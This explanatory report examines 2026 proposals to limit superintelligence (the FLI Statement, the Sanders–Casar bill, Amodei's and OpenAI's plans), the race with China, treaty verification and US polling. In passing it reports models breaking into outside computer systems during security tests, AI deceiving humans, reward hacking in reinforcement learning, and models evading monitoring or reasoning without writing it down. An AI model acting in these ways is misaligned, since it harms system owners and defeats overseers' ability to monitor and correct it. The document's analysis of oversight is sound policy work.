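AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed, responding to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. But the same skill can mislead people, depending on who writes the model's instructions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational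 AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political persuasion on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

STOC has tried using AI to reduce its workload. Before the 2026 deadline, authors could ask for a private automated review of their paper. If authors find their own mistakes, reviewers have fewer to look for. STOC's organisers promised not to store the papers or train models on them. In a survey that Google Research published afterwards, 97% of the authors who responded called the feedback helpful. That figure measures satisfaction, not how many errors the AI missed. Narayanan warns against going further and automating peer review itself, because AI would then decide the direction of research.

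MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to build and test tools for collective decisions now, so that officials already know and trust them if AI starts to accelerate research. They also want to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI. These proposals are sensible even for people who doubt that AI will accelerate research, since better deliberation would be useful anyway.

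None of these experiments needed superintelligence. Google DeepMind built its mediator on Chinchilla, a language model from early 2022, before ChatGPT. Today's models could probably do the job better, but it would be more useful for a city council or parliament to promise in advance to act on what the groups agree on.

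## Which limits are now proposed, and would they keep the benefits?

Several proposals would limit what companies build next, unlike better use of today's AI by parliaments and schools. They range from a permanent ban on superintelligence to short delays between models. President Trump wants no limit. We can compare these positions by what each would forbid or delay, who would decide, which benefits would stay available, and what would happen if rivals did not comply. Much of the urgency comes from security tests in 2026 in which models from several companies broke into outside computer systems, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts.

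### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

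In a note above the text, the Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No existing model does that, so the prohibition would not apply to today's models, including those that proved theorems and designed proteins in 2026. The organisers also say that AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems.

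In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi thought any reasonable version of the prohibition would have little effect on AI development for the next few years. He read it as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He wrote this in October 2025, before AI agents could do nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks. If AI is close to improving itself, the prohibition could affect ordinary training runs much sooner than he expected.

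The Statement does not say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public has accepted the plan. A few respected dissenters could prevent a scientific consensus for decades, and in Bostrom's models of optimal delay, people alive today would usually do better if superintelligence were launched sooner. The Statement also does not say what should happen if a country ignores the prohibition. These gaps would be serious in a law but are less serious in a petition, which can succeed just by showing politicians that many people share a concern.

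### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have tried to turn a similar idea into law. They unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026, when it still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some reports date the bill to 3 September, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office that day, described it as forthcoming.

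The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve.

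The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. The bill still deserves close study because any law banning superintelligence must define it.

### Which models would the Act catch?

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their early one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and included AI that somebody could easily modify to reach this level. The later press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

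The early wording would probably cover the leading models already in use. To be covered, a model needs only to match people at a broad range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra can do research calculations in physics, write programs and essays, translate, and explain tax law, which is a broad range in the ordinary sense. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the early wording, prosecutors could have used his statement as evidence that the model was covered.

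The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. So the early version would have removed the general models that proved the local smoothing conjecture and helped to design proteins. It would have allowed AlphaFold, the AI weather forecasts and the mammography system because each does only one thing. In practice, although the bill was presented as a ban on superintelligence, that version would have allowed little except narrow AI.

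The later wording is much narrower, mainly because "most domains" replaced "a broad range". But like the definitions of AGI that Fletcher and Khan criticised, it does not specify which humans to compare with. If a regulator listed 100 domains, a model that beat the average adult in 90 of them but the best expert in only 10 would be illegal by the first comparison and legal by the second. The result also depends on who writes the list. A model that is bad at judging pictures would be legal or illegal depending on whether the regulator counted vision as one domain or 20.

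If "human" means a leading expert, today's models would probably stay legal, and the scientific work done with them would continue. If it means an average person, some of today's models might already legally count as superintelligent. Congress could remove much of the doubt by naming the comparison group and the tests, but companies would then know which tests their models had to fail to stay legal.

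Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of how well it performs other tasks. This criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it is harder to test. A regulator couldn't observe the capability directly without risking the outcome itself, so it would have to rely on indirect evidence.

The bill therefore includes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. This ban could affect existing models more than the main definition does. Chatbots can already mislead people, and a model that helps design a protein to block a cancer signal may also be able to help with a toxin. A strict department could apply the rule to almost any frontier model.

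A more lenient limit could let developers keep a model if they removed the dangerous ability, and the sponsors' summary seems to allow this. Even that might reduce AI's medical benefits, because much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is also useful for making vaccines.

The pause would probably sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than an overly broad definition would. Casar says the pause would not cover all AI systems, and he is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up a new department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the agency took a year to open and another 18 months to issue its main mortgage rules. A pause of two and a half years would delay any discoveries the next models might lead to. Meanwhile, laboratories could keep testing the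 drugs and proteins that existing models had helped to design, which takes years anyway.

The bill would start the ban and the pause in the United States whether or not other countries joined. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against countries that kept developing superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

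### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei rejects a pause. His September plan would place outside evaluators among a company's staff, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Companies in democracies would also agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment research.

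*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and a slower pace for the most powerful models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) gives the details. A government agency could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and the agency could extend the wait. The law could also require adequate safeguards before companies train or deploy models above capability levels set by the agency.

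Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days and needs the newest one's help to begin the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to 180 to 210 days and slow progress by roughly a third to two-fifths. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would slow it by about a tenth. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers could do a lot with the previous model while they waited.

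This plan would keep nearly all the benefits. Existing models would stay on sale, new ones would arrive somewhat later, and safety research would be exempt from the wait. The plan also has no permanent ceiling, so anyone who thinks curing ageing requires superintelligence could still hope for a cure.

Amodei says a stop would be "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

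In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that the first reason seems to apply only if America stops alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or of how the company would notice if it couldn't. These are fair questions, and the second reason is also weaker than it looks, because people would keep the benefits of existing models during a pause and lose only those of later ones.

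Amodei and Sanders differ less than their language suggests. If the agency set a threshold that no company could yet meet safely, Amodei's law would also stop progress at the frontier for a while. The Act would stop companies at the outset and make them earn permission to continue, whereas Amodei would let them continue until they reached a threshold.

Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' critical post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original date and only Anthropic decides when the delay ends. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October document for investors. That makes the delay more believable, since companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, but less impressive as a new sacrifice.

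Embedded evaluators could in principle check such dates, but Zvi reports that AI companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also need to report to somebody who can act on what they find, which is one reason Amodei wants a law.

Some people distrust Amodei on this because he runs Anthropic, which the law would regulate. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have accused the company of using fear to get rules that favour it. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his second essay, Amodei proposes leaving states free to go further in most areas and keeping companies liable for harm they cause by carelessness. He is giving up protections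 that a company writing rules for its own benefit would want.

### OpenAI's ceiling

On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models are doing.

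In the statement, OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future, but it does not name anybody who could enforce this commitment. Amodei wants Congress to act, whereas UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI does say that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its business and it did not know whether its competitors followed similar standards.

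People would keep all the benefits now available, because the first threshold would apply to future models. How much they would lose later depends on where the thresholds are set. OpenAI has not given numbers, and its proposed measure, perplexity, makes thresholds hard to choose.

Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Researchers also call the underlying quantity "loss", and lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures. But he considers loss a poor basis for a limit, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

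Some of the figures he uses appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column is a general index of ability that Anthropic uses internally, and higher scores are better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. The same problem arises with Claude Sonnet, where three successive versions had almost the same loss while their ability rose from 130 to 140.

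Kaplan also expects companies to game a limit on loss. For instance, a company could leave some material out of pretraining and teach it to the model in the second stage. He worries that the limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to get high scores without doing the job.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone. But OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations, so the two companies' positions may be close. Kaplan would use tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also keep outside auditors and a waiting period.

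Perplexity has another weakness as the basis for a limit set relative to human ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models. By that measure, AI became superhuman years ago. Perplexity can be used to rank models against each other, but not to measure how far a model exceeds a doctor or a general.

Computing power is easier to measure, and some laws already use it. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But according to IT之家, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, and many used far less. A limit that looked strict when legislators wrote it could miss very capable models within a year or two.

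OpenAI's first condition, monitoring, might be the most restrictive part of its plan. Developers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work. But Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If companies applied the condition honestly, they might have to stop at the first threshold for a long time.

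### Trump's refusal and the hotline with China

Trump opposes all of these limits. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He said he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In the same speech he announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" sounds fake. So he was refusing to restrain AI in general, and it is unclear whether he has a view on systems far beyond human ability.

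His government has taken some smaller steps, none of which forbids companies from building anything. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he signed an order setting up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Amodei writes that a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

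China's leader, Xi Jinping, was in Washington on a state visit in the week of Trump's speech. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would not limit anyone's AI, but it suggests that both sides see some accidents as a shared problem. Amodei's own plan would be more demanding for China, because it combines safety talks with continued limits on selling it chips.

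The table compares the five positions. The entry for the Act uses its later definition.

| Position | What it forbids or delays | Who decides | Benefits that stay | If rivals do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until scientists and the public accept it | Not specified | All current ones | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence permanently, and new advanced models until there are rules | A new federal department | Narrow AI, and probably most of what current models do | The US stops anyway, and uses treaties and export controls |
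| Amodei | Using new models to build stronger ones for 60–90 days, and models without adequate safeguards | A federal agency, with outside auditors | All current ones, with later ones delayed | Chip controls keep China behind |
| OpenAI | Models beyond each threshold, until monitoring is good enough | Companies, under shared standards | All current ones | Not specified |
| Trump | Nothing | Companies | All, as fast as companies can deliver them | The US tries to win |

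### Does restraint just hand the lead to others?

The usual argument against all of these limits is that a company or country that holds back will be overtaken by one that doesn't, and the world will get the same dangerous AI slightly later from someone less careful. In an essay on 2028, Anthropic similarly argued that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules.

The argument for racing assumes that rivals would continue at nearly the same speed, and that their victory would be worse than the risks of racing. The first assumption is quite realistic for American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are often only a few months apart, so a long pause by one would mostly help the other. But a law covering both would solve this, which is why both want common rules.

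Limits are harder to impose on China because American law does not apply there. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would slow down too, since much of its progress comes from following American companies. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI, and researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimate that this alone should give them a 13-month lead. Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They may gain more by copying proven methods and buying training materials after the price has fallen.

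Some limits would reduce the American lead over China more than others. If American companies kept new models private for six more months while they tested them, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to copy them, so the lead might hardly change. Cutting the computing power that American companies use would reduce it more.

Sixteen is four doublings, so if a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, as the estimates suggest, each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by roughly three months. One halving would reduce a seven-month lead to about four months, and a second would leave almost nothing. The real loss would probably be smaller, because slower American progress would also leave China less to copy. On these numbers, the United States could keep its lead through the delays that Amodei proposes, but not through a unilateral halt of several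 years unless export controls also slowed China.

All these figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk suggests the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic puts its own lead over Chinese companies at six to 12 months, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese companies did not slow down at all.

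American companies have also started to hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects some distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, China will fall further behind and the United States will have more room to slow down. However, users can still see much of what an agent does when it programs, and programming is the skill most useful for building better AI.

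If AI started to improve itself quickly, it would be more dangerous for a country to fall behind. But the leading country would have less time to correct mistakes, and its lead would be worth little if it lost control of its own system.

The United States and China might agree on limits because neither government wants a system that obeys nobody, whichever of them builds it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill but has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Such a deal might also reduce the temptation to attack each other's data centres. Despite this shared interest, each side would still gain if it cheated undetected.

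A treaty would therefore need inspection, probably of chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a large cluster of them uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count them and check what they were running. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, if they ran at 40% of their full speed. A new building for that many chips would be hard to hide, but it would be much easier to disguise the training as other work in a data centre that already had 200,000 chips. Hiding it will become easier still as companies learn to train strong models with less computing.

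The Institute for Progress wants the government to speed up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. This seems worthwhile under almost any policy, since the technology takes years to develop and a treaty may need it at short notice. The institute also wants to extend the American lead in AI, to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations.

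Countries may not have to wait for a treaty before acting. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan that put international coordination before serious regulation at home. It now thinks it may be better to begin at home, as it explains in *How to pace the US frontier*. Rules for American companies would give inspectors practice and show other countries what compliance looks like. China poses only a modest threat to a short delay, which supports this approach, but a permanent ban would eventually need China's agreement.

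### What the public wants

Two of the proposals give the public a role. The Statement requires public support, and OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed people. American polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread worry about AI but less agreement about what to do.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which is far from strong public buy-in. This result does not show how many of these opponents would support a permanent ban, or would change their minds if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

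Most other polls asked about AI in general, and the answers depend heavily on the wording:

- Politico's pollster, Public First, questioned 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know.
- A CBS News survey of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*
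- The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the results as 64% too fast, 8% too slow and 27% about right.

The first two polls seem to conflict, although they took place within a week of each other. One likely reason is that Politico's question offered only a pause or continued development. People who wanted slower development had to choose one of these or say they did not know.

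Questions about extinction show a similar effect, since people can easily be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about various possible consequences of AI.

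The polls show more support for oversight than for any particular limit. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such standards would fit both Amodei's plan and the Act. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.
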